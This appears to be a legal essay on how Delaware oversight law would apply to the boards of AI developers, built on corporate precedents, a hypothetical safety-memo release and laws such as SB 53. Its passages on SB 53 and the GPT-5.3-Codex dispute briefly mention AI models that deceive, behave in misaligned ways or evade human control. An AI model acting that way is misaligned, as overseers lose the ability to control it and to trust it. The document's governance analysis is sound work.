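The lack of a ruling on AI is weak evidence of how a court would rule. Delaware judges develop this doctrine only when a company suffers a loss and someone sues, and they reason by analogy from one industry to another. In 2021 no aircraft case closely resembled Boeing's, but Zurn still applied the reasoning from the ice cream case. The point about regulation is more serious, though California's SB 53 partly resolves it. A large developer that departs from its published framework now breaks the law, so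 the framework is a compliance matter for its board. Strine also spoke of Blue Bell's central "consumer safety and legal compliance issue", so he plainly cared about more than regulatory paperwork, but the law also covered the danger he was describing. Model safety probably qualifies as mission-critical for a developer bound by SB 53, at least for the risks that the act covers. The outcome is much harder to predict for dangers that no law addresses.

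### The system Boeing built

Boeing's settlement required it to create a board committee on aerospace safety, send that committee regular reports, and have at least three directors with relevant expertise. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The committee also received updates on a program for employees to report safety concerns.

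On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had opened the plug to repair rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it. Stockholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case in August 2026 (Zurn, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

This time the stockholders could not plausibly claim that the board had no system, so they argued that it had ignored red flags. Ninety-five pages of their complaint covered reports that the directors had received about manufacturing problems. Zurn replied that this theory risked turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. The reports showed that the board was paying attention to general risks while managers worked on them.

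The complaint also described whistleblowers who said Boeing had retaliated against them. Zurn did not treat their accounts as red flags, because the stockholders had not alleged that the board knew of them or that the directors had acted in bad faith by failing to set up a system for reporting such accounts to the board.

### The memo that never arrived

Suppose that in version A of the hypothetical case, where the memo stops with the executives, the board has no committee responsible for model safety, gets no regular safety reports, and has no rule about internal objections. The chief executive sometimes mentions upcoming launches, and at the last meeting he told the directors that testing was going well. After the release, someone uses the model to cause great damage, and the company loses billions.

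The stockholders would have a case much like Marchand's. The directors could point to the company's framework, safety team and internal tests, but these, like Blue Bell's sanitation manual and laboratory, show only that managers had a system. The chief executive's remark about testing would not help much either, since he chose to report the good news and left out the memo. The directors might add that the memo was only ten days old and that they were not due to meet before the release. But a board that sees its managers only a few times a year needs a way to hear about urgent problems between meetings, and this board had never asked for one.

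The directors' best defense is that no law in version A makes the framework binding. They could argue that departing from it was a business decision, and that neither *Marchand* nor the Boeing ruling requires a board to monitor every business risk. A judge who read the two cases as mainly about public safety might still let the claim proceed, but one who read them as about legal compliance would probably dismiss it unless the stockholders could identify another law that the release risked breaking.

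If SB 53 covered the company, its directors would also be entitled to the quarterly reports from the anonymous channel. Unlike Blue Bell's food safety rules, this requirement is directed at the board, so a company that followed it would have at least one board-level source of information. But that source is narrow, because it depends on an employee choosing to use the channel and would not include a memo sent to the chief executive in the ordinary way.

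If the board did have a safety committee and required executives to send it unresolved objections, but one executive failed to do so, the directors would almost certainly win, as AmSouth's did. The executive would be the more natural defendant. In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court also revived a claim against Kruse and Bridges for disregarding the contamination.

### A minimal system

Boards have a good deal of advice about what to set up. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in Paul, Weiss' *Board Oversight of Mission-Critical Regulatory Issues*, took two options from the 2021 Boeing ruling. A board can name the subject in a committee's charter or put it on its own regular agenda, and in either case it should make sure that management's reports give the full picture. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, also from a law firm, recommends ranking AI uses by risk, assigning someone responsibility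 for them, and making the escalation paths explicit. For a company that releases AI models, a minimal system would contain the following:

- a board committee whose charter names model safety, or a regular place for the subject on the full board's agenda;
- a written rule that executives must send the board the main test results and any unresolved internal objection before a release, whether or not they agree with the objection;
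- safety reports on a fixed schedule, with a faster route for anything that cannot wait until the next meeting;
- a way for safety staff to reach a director without going through the executives who want to launch;
- minutes that show what the directors received and whether they discussed it.

A court would probably accept less. Strine mentioned committees, reporting rules and outside monitors as examples of what had protected directors in earlier cases, but did not require all of them. The rule about objections goes further than anything in his opinion, but it matters most in version A. Without it, the directors could receive test scores every quarter and never learn that the people who ran the tests opposed the release.

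The system also has to work in practice. According to Mondaq, recent Court of Chancery decisions suggest that the court is more willing to let claims proceed where a board's compliance arrangements were superficial. A safety committee that never met would therefore give its members little protection.

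## Boards that were warned: the drug and infant formula cases

The second branch of the oversight duty covers directors who receive a warning and knowingly ignore it. Stockholders who sue under this branch must show that the warning reached the directors and concerned something serious, that the directors knowingly failed to respond, and that this failure harmed the company.

The closest precedent to a model release involves a cancer drug. Its maker depended on that one product, had agreed in advance how to measure the drug's success, and was racing a competitor to market.

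### The lung cancer trial at Clovis

In 2014 Clovis Oncology had no products on the market. Its most promising drug was rociletinib, or Roci, a treatment for a type of lung cancer, with an estimated market of $3 billion a year. AstraZeneca was developing a rival drug, Tagrisso. Clovis adopted RECIST, a widely used standard for judging cancer drugs, for its trial. The main measure was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a meaningful amount.

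A tumor may look smaller on one scan but not on the next, so a response counts as confirmed only when a later scan also shows the shrinkage. If 60 of 100 patients respond on the first scan and later scans confirm 40 of those responses, the response rate is 60 percent counting every response and 40 percent counting only confirmed ones. The stockholders who later sued said that RECIST and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed only the confirmed rate.

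Clovis reported a response rate for its cancer drug that included unconfirmed responses, as if it met the trial's standard, which counted only confirmed ones. Vice Chancellor Slights's opinion in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) set out what the board had seen. The Delaware Supreme Court had reversed his Blue Bell ruling that June.

| Date | What the board saw | What the company told the public |
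|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, with a remark that the rate would improve after second and third scans | 58%, on investor calls and in an August press release |
| Fall 2014 | 63% for Roci, partly unconfirmed, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso | "Similar" rates for the two drugs, then 67% for Roci |
| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60%, and possibly less than 50%, by mid-March | The earlier rates again, in an annual report that the directors signed |
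| April 2015 | 37.1% to 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
| October 2015 | 46%, labeled as a mix of unconfirmed and confirmed responses | 60%, in early November |

After the August press release, the board also saw a report that later scans confirmed only 80 percent of unconfirmed responses. An unconfirmed response rate of 58 percent could therefore mean a confirmed rate as low as 46 percent. Yet in July 2015 every director signed a prospectus that gave the response rate as 60 percent, and Clovis raised more than $316 million. A week earlier, management had received final data showing a rate of 42 percent.

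In November the FDA told Clovis executives that it would count only confirmed responses. Clovis then announced that the confirmed response rate was between 28 and 34 percent. Its stock fell 70 percent, erasing more than $1 billion in market value. The company withdrew its application for approval the following May.

Slights doubted that the stockholders could show that Clovis had no reporting system. A board committee oversaw compliance with FDA rules, and the directors reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. But those facts weakened the directors' defense under the second branch, because people who had spent hours discussing Roci could not plausibly claim to have missed the problem. Several had run drug or medical companies, and one had led many clinical trials. Slights inferred that they understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed responses, and let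 the claim proceed.

The directors argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results and that the distinction was a technical detail. Slights could not resolve that dispute on a motion to dismiss, and he acknowledged that the stockholders' version might not hold up later. *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Walsh and Mozal, 2019) describes the decision as the first since *Marchand* to let an oversight claim past that stage.

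Nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone told the Clovis board to stop. The warnings were labels and forecasts in management's own slides. An AI company's directors could receive a similar warning even if nobody inside the company objected. For example, the company might advertise a good result from an early safety test while the board's own papers showed that the result had not held up when staff repeated the test. Directors would find the same warning much harder to overlook in a memo from the safety team.

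### How a warning reaches the directors

The directors of Regions Financial, which runs a bank with about 1,700 branches, received a more direct warning. From 2018, Regions charged overdraft fees to some customers who had enough money when they made a purchase but not when the bank processed it. In November 2019 its former deputy general counsel, Jeffrey Lee, sent the board a draft lawsuit. He wrote that the fees were illegal, that he had tried to get the bank to stop charging them as early as March, and that the bank had fired him for raising the issue. He also alleged that executives were delaying an end to the fees until they had a plan to bring in more overdraft revenue.

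Regions settled with Lee within two weeks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (2025). The bank kept charging the fees until July 2021, twenty months after his warning. In 2022 it paid $191 million under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau order, without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $141 million went to customers and $50 million was a penalty.

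In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick treated Lee's draft as a red flag but rejected other items the stockholder listed. Regulators had warned about such fees in a public webinar, and other banks had paid large settlements, but the stockholder had not shown that the Regions board learned of these events. Letters from two senators did not count either, because they asked for information or urged banks to suspend fees during the pandemic and did not accuse Regions of breaking the law. The court could still use public information to infer what the directors understood from the documents they did read. By the same reasoning, a published study of the dangers of a rival's model would probably not be a red flag for an AI company's board, but it would make a similar memo from the company's own safety team harder to dismiss.

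A warning sent to one director may have reached the others. In October 2020 an agent at the real estate company eXp sent three executives an eleven-page memo alleging that two top agents were drugging and assaulting women at company events. One of the three executives, Jason Gesing, also sat on the board. The allegations did not appear in the board's minutes, and the directors argued that a court should not infer Gesing had told them.

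McCormick disagreed in *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford* (2026). She found it hard to believe that nobody had told any director about such grave accusations, especially after similar ones had spread widely on Facebook a month earlier. Another director was also said to have raised the matter with the board in early 2021. The lack of any mention in the minutes did not rule out the inference that directors knew of the reports, because either they had not discussed them or someone had left the discussion out. If an AI company's chief executive sits on the board and receives a safety memo, the other directors may therefore have trouble claiming they never heard of it, at least until they can present evidence.

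A long public record can support the same inference. Between 1993 and 1999 the FDA inspected Abbott Laboratories' diagnostics plants thirteen times and sent the company four warning letters. Abbott then agreed to pay $100 million and to stop selling many of its diagnostic tests. In *In re Abbott Laboratories Derivative Shareholders Litigation* (2003), the federal appeals court in Chicago inferred that the directors knew of the violations and decided not to act. Abbott is an Illinois corporation, but the court relied on Delaware cases. Six years of letters, inspections and press coverage made it implausible that the directors didn't know, which a single memo written ten days before a launch would not do.

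In October 2021 a former employee of Abbott's infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan, sent the FDA a 34-page document alleging that the plant had falsified records and released formula without proper testing. Workplace safety regulators had forwarded an earlier complaint to Abbott in February 2021. Inspectors later found dangerous bacteria in the plant, and in February 2022 Abbott recalled formula and shut the plant down, which worsened a national shortage. Stockholders sued the directors, alleging that they had ignored warnings about the plant, and in August 2024 a federal judge in Illinois let the fiduciary duty claim proceed.

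A regulator's complaint to a company does not automatically reach the company's directors. The same would be true of a safety researcher's report to California's attorney general under SB 53. Stockholders would need evidence that the attorney general's questions, or the report, reached the board.

### A red flag or one side of an argument

The warning also has to be specific enough to alert a reasonable reader to the danger. eXp's directors dismissed an agent's email about drugging and harassment as "conclusory rhetoric". McCormick pointed out that it named people and events, and that a board that found it vague could have asked for more detail. A safety memo that identifies the model, the test and the threshold is a much clearer warning than one that says the company is moving too fast, but directors who receive the vaguer memo can easily ask its author for specifics.

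A clear memo is harder to judge when other experts dispute it. Suppose the safety team reports that the model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the research team replies that the test gave credit for instructions no novice could follow. Both teams may be sincere. The directors do not have to side with the safety team just because it is more cautious, since the business judgment rule protects a choice between two reasoned views.

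The Clovis directors similarly argued that the rules on unconfirmed responses were open to interpretation. Slights replied that they should at least have asked questions about the slides. He also refused, at that stage, to let them rely on management, because the slides showed that the rate was partly unconfirmed and because the executives were under pressure to keep up with Tagrisso. An executive with a launch date to meet is under similar pressure, so a rebuttal of the safety team's memo protects the directors better if it comes from someone with less to gain from the release.

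A disputed memo can still be a red flag, but the directors then need to learn what the two sides disagree about and why one of them is more convincing. If they do that honestly, they have made a judgment about evidence, and a court should not hold them liable for getting it wrong. They have not done it if the chief executive tells them that the safety team "had some concerns, which we addressed" and nobody asks whether the team agrees.

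Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which concerns AI systems that modify themselves, draws a similar line. It argues that weak governance alone does not establish bad faith, but that the case changes if someone specifically told the directors about a risk and they went ahead without asking for adequate reports on it. This is an argument about how courts should apply the older cases, and no court has adopted it as a rule for AI.

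The opioid litigation against AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, suggests that a lawsuit may not end quickly even if events or another court later prove the safety team wrong. The company had agreed to pay more than $6 billion to settle claims over its distribution of opioids. Stockholders alleged that the directors had knowingly let the company fail to report suspicious orders.

Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claim in December 2022 because a federal judge in West Virginia had found after a trial that the company had complied with the law. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed a year later in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis* (2023), holding that Laster should not have treated another judge's findings as established facts when he ruled on a motion to dismiss. Later evidence that a model was safe could still help directors at trial, or show that the release caused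 no loss.

### What counts as a response

Directors who try in good faith to fix a problem usually win, even if they do not fix it completely. In January 2023, Laster let a claim against McDonald's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, go forward, but in March he dismissed the claim against the company's directors. He accepted that the directors may have learned of numerous red flags about sexual harassment, including Fairhurst's own conduct, but concluded that the complaint did not support an inference that they had failed to respond.

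The board began to act within a month. According to McCormick's later summary of the case, the board updated the company's harassment policy, hired a specialist organization, set up a new hotline and training, and stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. The company also halved Fairhurst's bonus and gave him a last chance. Stockholders might reasonably have wanted the board to fire him at once, but that disagreement did not show that the board had failed to respond. The dismissal also ended the case against Fairhurst, because a board that did not face likely liability could decide for itself whether the company should sue him.

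The speed and size of a response should fit the problem. GoPro's board recalled a defective product within days of online videos showing the defect. At TransUnion, a credit reporting company, some problems took longer to solve, but the board acted almost immediately on the advice of outside lawyers and received regular updates. McCormick noted that stopping a practice or recalling a product may be enough for a contained problem. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it in much the same way. If the company releases the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take them back, so its directors have to deal with a serious warning before the release.

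AmerisourceBergen's directors faced an earlier lawsuit over cancer drugs. One of its subsidiaries had pooled the small surplus left in drug vials and sold it in syringes without following sterility rules. The warnings included a law firm's review that found gaps in the company's compliance program, a whistleblower suit by a former executive, and a federal subpoena. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock let the stockholders' claim proceed in *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou* (2020), reasoning that the board might have knowingly ignored those warnings. The directors had received several chances over several years to ask what the subsidiary was doing, so the court did not need a single document describing the whole scheme. Stanford Law School puts the company's criminal and civil penalties at $885 million.

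The Regions board did more than that. After Lee's complaint, the company hired a law firm to review its overdraft practices, and the firm sent the audit committee a memorandum on December 27, 2019. That month the committee's chair told the full board that the bank would change its practices within 14 to 18 months. McCormick nevertheless inferred that the directors might have kept the fees on purpose while the bank looked for other revenue. The consumer bureau had reached the same conclusion about the bank.

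Corporate lawyers have treated the ruling as a warning. Ducayet and Armbruster explain in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* that hiring outside lawyers without promptly fixing the problem does not automatically defeat an inference of bad faith. The National Law Review stresses that such claims usually fail if the directors took some action. But the Regions directors knew of an allegation that the bank was illegally taking customers' money every day, and the bank could have stopped. An investigation into whether a model is dangerous would look much better if the company delayed the release until it had the answer. If the company released the model first and investigated for a year and a half, its case would closely resemble Regions.

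The defendants asked for an early appeal, arguing that the decision conflicted with others. The Delaware Supreme Court refused the request in *John M. Turner, Jr. v. Katherine Richards Brewer* (2025) because Chief Justice Collins Seitz saw no exceptional circumstances that would justify an early appeal. The court did not endorse McCormick's reasoning by refusing, and the directors can still win at a later stage.

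At eXp, the board's response made the directors look worse. A director, whom the opinion calls the Whistleblower, heard reports from 20 agents and consulted the company's outside lawyers in April 2022. She told the other directors that the lawyers recommended an independent investigation, gave them a list of reforms, and warned that an internal inquiry would look like foxes guarding the henhouse. The board then set up an internal inquiry led by people who had helped reject a complainant's request, adopted none of the Whistleblower's reforms, and did not put her up for reelection.

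The company had ended its contract with one of the accused agents in 2020, but it kept paying him, and it kept the other agent until victims sued in 2023. McCormick called these measures "so weak as to support the inference of a bad-faith decision". Thompson Coburn's *Why ‘Mission-Critical’ Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* advises that even a "wrong" response is better than none. That advice is sound for an honest mistake, but it would not have helped this board.

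The stockholders brought a separate claim against eXp's chief executive, Glenn Sanford, alleging that he covered up the reports and retaliated against the director. That claim does not depend on passive neglect. An AI executive who hid an internal objection from the board, or pushed out the person who raised it, could face the same kind of claim.

### Connecting the warning to the loss

The company's loss has to be of the kind that the warning described. McCormick applied this test to a 2019 order against another bank, USAA, which the Regions board had discussed. That order also concerned overdraft fees, but they arose from different violations, such as ignoring customers' requests to stop payments, so she did not treat it as a red flag for Regions' own conduct. If a safety team warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company later pays a large fine because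 the model leaked customers' data, the warning would do little to support a claim over the fine.

Stockholders must also show that the directors' failure caused the loss. Slights warned that this would be hard at Clovis because Roci may not have worked. Better oversight would not have made the drug effective, but it might still have kept Clovis from misleading investors. Misleading them had led Clovis to settle one securities suit for $142 million in cash and stock and to pay a $20 million federal penalty.

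Causation could be easier to prove after a model release, since holding the model back would have prevented the harm it did. The directors might answer that a criminal could have carried out the same attack with a rival's model. Even in that case, the company would probably have avoided its own legal costs and the loss of customers.

### The memo that arrived: versions B and C

In versions B and C of the hypothetical case, the directors read the safety team's memo before the release. The memo says that the model crosses the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, but the research team thinks the test overstated the danger. Months after the release, someone uses the model in an attack, and the company loses billions. The warning was specific, and the loss matches it. The two versions differ in what the directors did after reading the memo.

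In version B, they questioned both sides and gave written reasons for releasing the model. Their minutes might read:

> The directors had read the safety team's memo and the research team's written reply. The head of safety told the board, without the chief executive present, that the model crossed the threshold and that her team opposed the release. The head of research said that six of the nine successful answers relied on equipment a novice could not obtain. Two directors asked whether outside biologists had checked this. The biologists had, and both sides accepted their count. The board judged that the remaining risk was low enough for a release with new filters and weekly reports on misuse. The head of safety maintained her objection. The board will reconsider the release if any report shows a successful attempt to get around the filters.

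These minutes show that the directors knew of the objection, questioned the answer to it and had a reason for their choice. They also record that the head of safety still disagreed. This protects the board from the charge that it heard only a softened version of the objection, though it may look damaging. The business judgment rule should therefore protect the directors, whichever team read the test correctly.

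The directors could still lose that protection after the release. If the weekly reports showed people getting around the filters and the board did nothing, stockholders could cite new red flags and a written promise to act on them. The reasons also have to be genuine. An email between directors saying that the launch date was fixed and the meeting was for show would undo much of the benefit of the minutes.

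In version C, the directors read the same memo and did nothing. Their minutes might record only that the chief executive updated the board on the launch. The board's electronic records would show that every director had opened the memo. The stockholders could argue from Clovis that the directors understood the warning but let the company go ahead, and from Boeing that they treated a safety problem as somebody else's job. The directors could not point to any response like those at McDonald's or TransUnion.

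If the directors argued that they had chosen to leave the matter to the executives, that defense would be weak without a record of the choice, as the silent minutes at eXp showed. If the minutes recorded even a short discussion in which the directors asked why the executives disagreed with the memo and received a plausible answer, the case would be closer to version B. Minutes stating only that the board "received and noted" the memo would prove that the directors knew about it, but would not show that they responded.

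Morrison Foerster advises boards to have their minutes show, in summary, that directors discussed such warnings, asked questions and directed action. The minutes have to be accurate, because stockholders can compare them with emails and other documents. Even accurate minutes may not win an early dismissal. In Clovis, Slights refused to let the defendants override the complaint's specific allegations with documents the company had selected. At Regions, the minutes helped the stockholder by showing how long the board was prepared to wait.

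The best defense in version C is still that the release was legal. Its legality also distinguishes the case from the precedents, since Clovis had to follow its trial protocol and FDA rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found Regions' fees illegal.

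## When a dangerous release breaks no law

The directors' best defense in version C is that the release was legal, and Delaware courts take that defense seriously. They have let oversight claims proceed mainly where directors appeared to ignore violations of law. They usually treat other dangers to a company as business risk, which directors are free to take on. No Delaware court has held directors liable for failing to monitor business risk alone.

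### Heavy losses at Citigroup, Marriott and SolarWinds

Citigroup lost billions of dollars in 2007 and 2008 on investments tied to subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). It had about $55 billion at stake, and in January 2008 it announced a write-down of $18.1 billion. Stockholders accused the directors of ignoring years of warnings. A newspaper columnist had described a housing bubble in May 2005, a large subprime lender had closed all 229 of its retail offices in 2006, other lenders had gone bankrupt, and rating agencies had downgraded mortgage bonds in July 2007.

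Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) and let only a claim about the departing chief executive's pay package go forward. The bank's risk committee met eleven times in 2006 and twelve in 2007, and the stockholders did not explain what was wrong with it. The warnings they cited were public signs of a worsening market, and none pointed to wrongdoing inside the bank.

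Chandler's main reason was that banks earn money by taking risks. A board can judge a risk correctly and still suffer an unlikely, very large loss, and a judge who already knows the outcome cannot reliably tell bad luck from bad judgment. In a footnote, he asked why, if directors could be liable for failing to foresee the crash, they should not also be liable for failing to profit from it.

Marriott's directors received a more specific warning. The company bought the hotel group Starwood for $13 billion in September 2016. The following February, its chief information officer told the board that Starwood did not routinely replace sensitive data with meaningless codes. Starwood also did not require its hotels to use point-to-point encryption or follow the payment card industry's security standards. In September 2018 Marriott detected an intruder in Starwood's reservation system. It later learned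 that the breach had begun in 2014 and had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Lori Will agreed that cybersecurity had become a "central compliance risk" that boards should monitor, but she dismissed the case. Marriott's directors had received regular reports, and management was moving Starwood's systems to Marriott's standards. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the case, the standards Starwood failed to meet were set by industry and not required by law. Will also reasoned that the hacker had broken the law and that Marriott was the victim.

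SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which gave them a way into the systems of up to 18,000 customers. The company discovered the attack in December 2020, and its shares lost almost 40 percent of their value.

The stockholders pointed to several warnings. In 2017 the company's cybersecurity strategist told executives that its defenses were poor, and he later resigned. In February 2019 managers briefed a board committee on how serious the risk was. That November an outsider told the company's technical staff about an insecure password, "solarwinds123". The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack came to light.

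In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. The password and the strategist's complaints had never reached the directors. The briefing had described a general threat without asking for any action, and Glasscock regarded it as an instance of the board exercising oversight. Federal securities regulators had issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide, but neither was positive law on how a company must protect its systems. He accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for such a company and that the board's silence looked poor in hindsight, but he thought this suggested carelessness rather than bad faith. SC Media (2023) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in May 2023 for the reasons he had given.

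Of the three, SolarWinds is most like an AI developer whose model is misused, because its own product carried the harm to its customers. Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to anything the board had done to make the directors liable. An AI developer could make the same argument if a customer used its model to attack a power company. The argument would be weaker if the safety team had warned the directors to expect that kind of attack.

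### Could business risk ever be enough?

Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) says that Chandler's ruling recognized in theory a duty to oversee business performance but made it nearly impossible to enforce. The law firm represented defendants in the case. Chandler did write that a plaintiff might succeed "under some set of facts", and Glasscock could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable.

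Version C might be extreme enough. The stockholders in the three earlier cases had other problems besides the lack of a legal violation. The warnings at Citigroup were about the whole market, Marriott's managers were working on the problem, and nobody told SolarWinds' directors about the password. In version C, the directors' own staff gave them a specific warning about the product they were about to release, and the directors did not respond.

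Stockholders could also argue that the risk of a deadly attack carried out with an AI model should not be called "business risk," because the victims never agreed to bear it, as investors do when they buy bank shares in the hope of a higher return. The directors would answer that they owe their duties to the corporation, and that for the corporation such an attack is a financial risk like any other. That answer fits the existing cases better, so the directors would probably win, although their position would be less secure than that of Citigroup's board.

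### Profiting from illegal conduct at Massey Energy

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. An investigation commissioned by the state's governor blamed inadequate ventilation, poorly maintained water sprayers, and a shortage of the crushed limestone that keeps coal dust from igniting. It found that the company had frequently and knowingly broken the law. Miners had complained about the ventilation, and senior managers had told them not to worry.

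Massey's directors had good reason to worry about safety. In 2008 the company had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over an earlier fire that killed two miners. A jury had awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said Massey had fired him for reporting violations. To settle an earlier stockholder suit, the board had created a safety committee that reported quarterly, but the number of violations kept rising. In 2009 regulators issued Massey 10,653 safety citations and orders. The directors still kept Don Blankenship as chief executive, even though he had once told mine superintendents to ignore any instruction except to "run coal".

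Massey's directors argued that regulators had become stricter with every coal company and that some of Massey's safety figures were improving. In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), Strine thought those arguments would deserve careful attention at a trial but would not get the case dismissed. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Delaware's corporation statute allows companies to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts. Directors who knowingly have a company seek profit by breaking the law are therefore disloyal to it, even if it makes money. They may lobby to change a law, but until it changes they must try in good faith to have the company obey it.

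Stockholders had asked Strine, then a vice chancellor, to block Massey's sale to a competitor. He refused, without deciding whether the directors were liable. He expected the stockholders' claims against the directors to survive a motion to dismiss but thought it would be hard to prove what each director had known and intended. The sale ended the stockholders' right to sue on Massey's behalf, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case before trial in 2017, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017).

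Marriott and Massey both had board committees, regular reports and plans to improve. Marriott's slow repair of weak security was a business decision because no law required the stronger protections, whereas each month of delay at Massey meant more violations. A safety team's objection likewise carries much more weight if the team identifies a law that the release would break.

### Statutes that make a framework binding

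Until 2026, a frontier framework in the United States had roughly the same legal weight as the payment card standards at Marriott. A company that ignored its own framework might embarrass itself or mislead its investors, but it broke no law about model safety. California's SB 53 changed this for large developers.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, and chooses safeguards. The framework must also explain how the company reviews the test results and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Other required subjects include outside testing, the security of unreleased models, and the danger that a model used internally could evade human control. The developer must comply with its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements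 about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The act allows only the state attorney general to sue for these penalties, although Stanford Law School expects them to come from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

The act lets each company write its own limits and then holds the company to them. It does not set a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. A very dangerous release can therefore be lawful if the company's framework is lenient or vague.

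New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced the ban with requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, modeled on California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

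The European Union's AI Act regulates the release more directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Departing from the code is not automatically illegal, but the company must then show in another way that it has met the act's requirements.

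| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

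SB 53 still bound developers in September 2026, despite federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Not For Private Gain said that month that OpenAI could face penalties under it. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. But an executive order cannot cancel a state statute, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws. The White House accord signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not displace SB 53 and is not itself positive law.

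### Version D: a careful decision to break the law

In version D, SB 53 covers the company, which has promised in its framework not to release a model above the danger threshold until outside experts have tested the safeguards. The safety team writes in its memo that the model is above the threshold and that the outside tests will take another six weeks. The directors question the safety team, the research team and the general counsel, who tells them that releasing the model now would breach the framework and that the fine could reach $1 million. The chief executive estimates that waiting would cost $300 million in sales. The directors conclude that the real danger is small, record their reasons, and approve the release.

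These directors prepared as thoroughly as those in version B, but the business judgment rule would not protect them. They knew the release was unlawful and chose it because it was profitable, conduct that Strine called disloyal in *Massey*. Exculpation would not help them either, since it does not cover knowing violations of law. The stockholders' best evidence would be the board's careful minutes, which show that every director understood the legal advice.

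Delaware law does not let directors treat the fine as the price of an early release, even though a $1 million penalty would hardly deter a company that expects to earn $300 million. Stockholders could still recover only if the company suffered a loss, and if nothing went wrong, it would have lost only the fine and some legal costs. If someone used the model in an attack that the outside tests would probably have led the company to prevent, the directors could face a claim for billions.

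The directors could lawfully have changed the framework first. SB 53 allows a developer to revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the board had honestly decided that the outside tests were unnecessary and removed the requirement before the release, the case would have become much like version B. Having to defend the change in public might have discouraged the company from making it. Revising the framework after the release would not undo the violation.

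The outcome would also differ if the general counsel had advised that the release complied. Directors who honestly accept a reasoned legal opinion do not intend to break the law, even if a court later rejects the opinion. Stanford Law School similarly argues that a breach of SB 53 does not prove bad faith by itself. The opinion would protect the directors much less if they had pressed the general counsel for a particular answer or kept the safety team's memo from her.

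### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Real cases are likely to be less clear than version D. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The group said that the framework required safeguards against deceptive or otherwise misaligned behavior in such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

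OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It said neither its tests nor its Safety Advisory Group had found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The matter was still only an allegation in September, when Not For Private Gain mentioned it.

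OpenAI's reading is plausible enough that stockholders would struggle to show its directors knowingly approved a violation. But once outsiders have publicly identified the disputed sentence, directors can ask the company to rewrite it or get a legal opinion on it before the next release. If they do neither, and the safety team raises the same objection again, a judge may be less willing to believe they thought the release was lawful.

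### Whether companies now promise less

Some critics expect enforceable frameworks to become weaker. Every specific promise in a binding document gives the attorney general something to enforce and stockholders a possible claim of bad faith, so a cautious lawyer would remove any promise the company might not keep.

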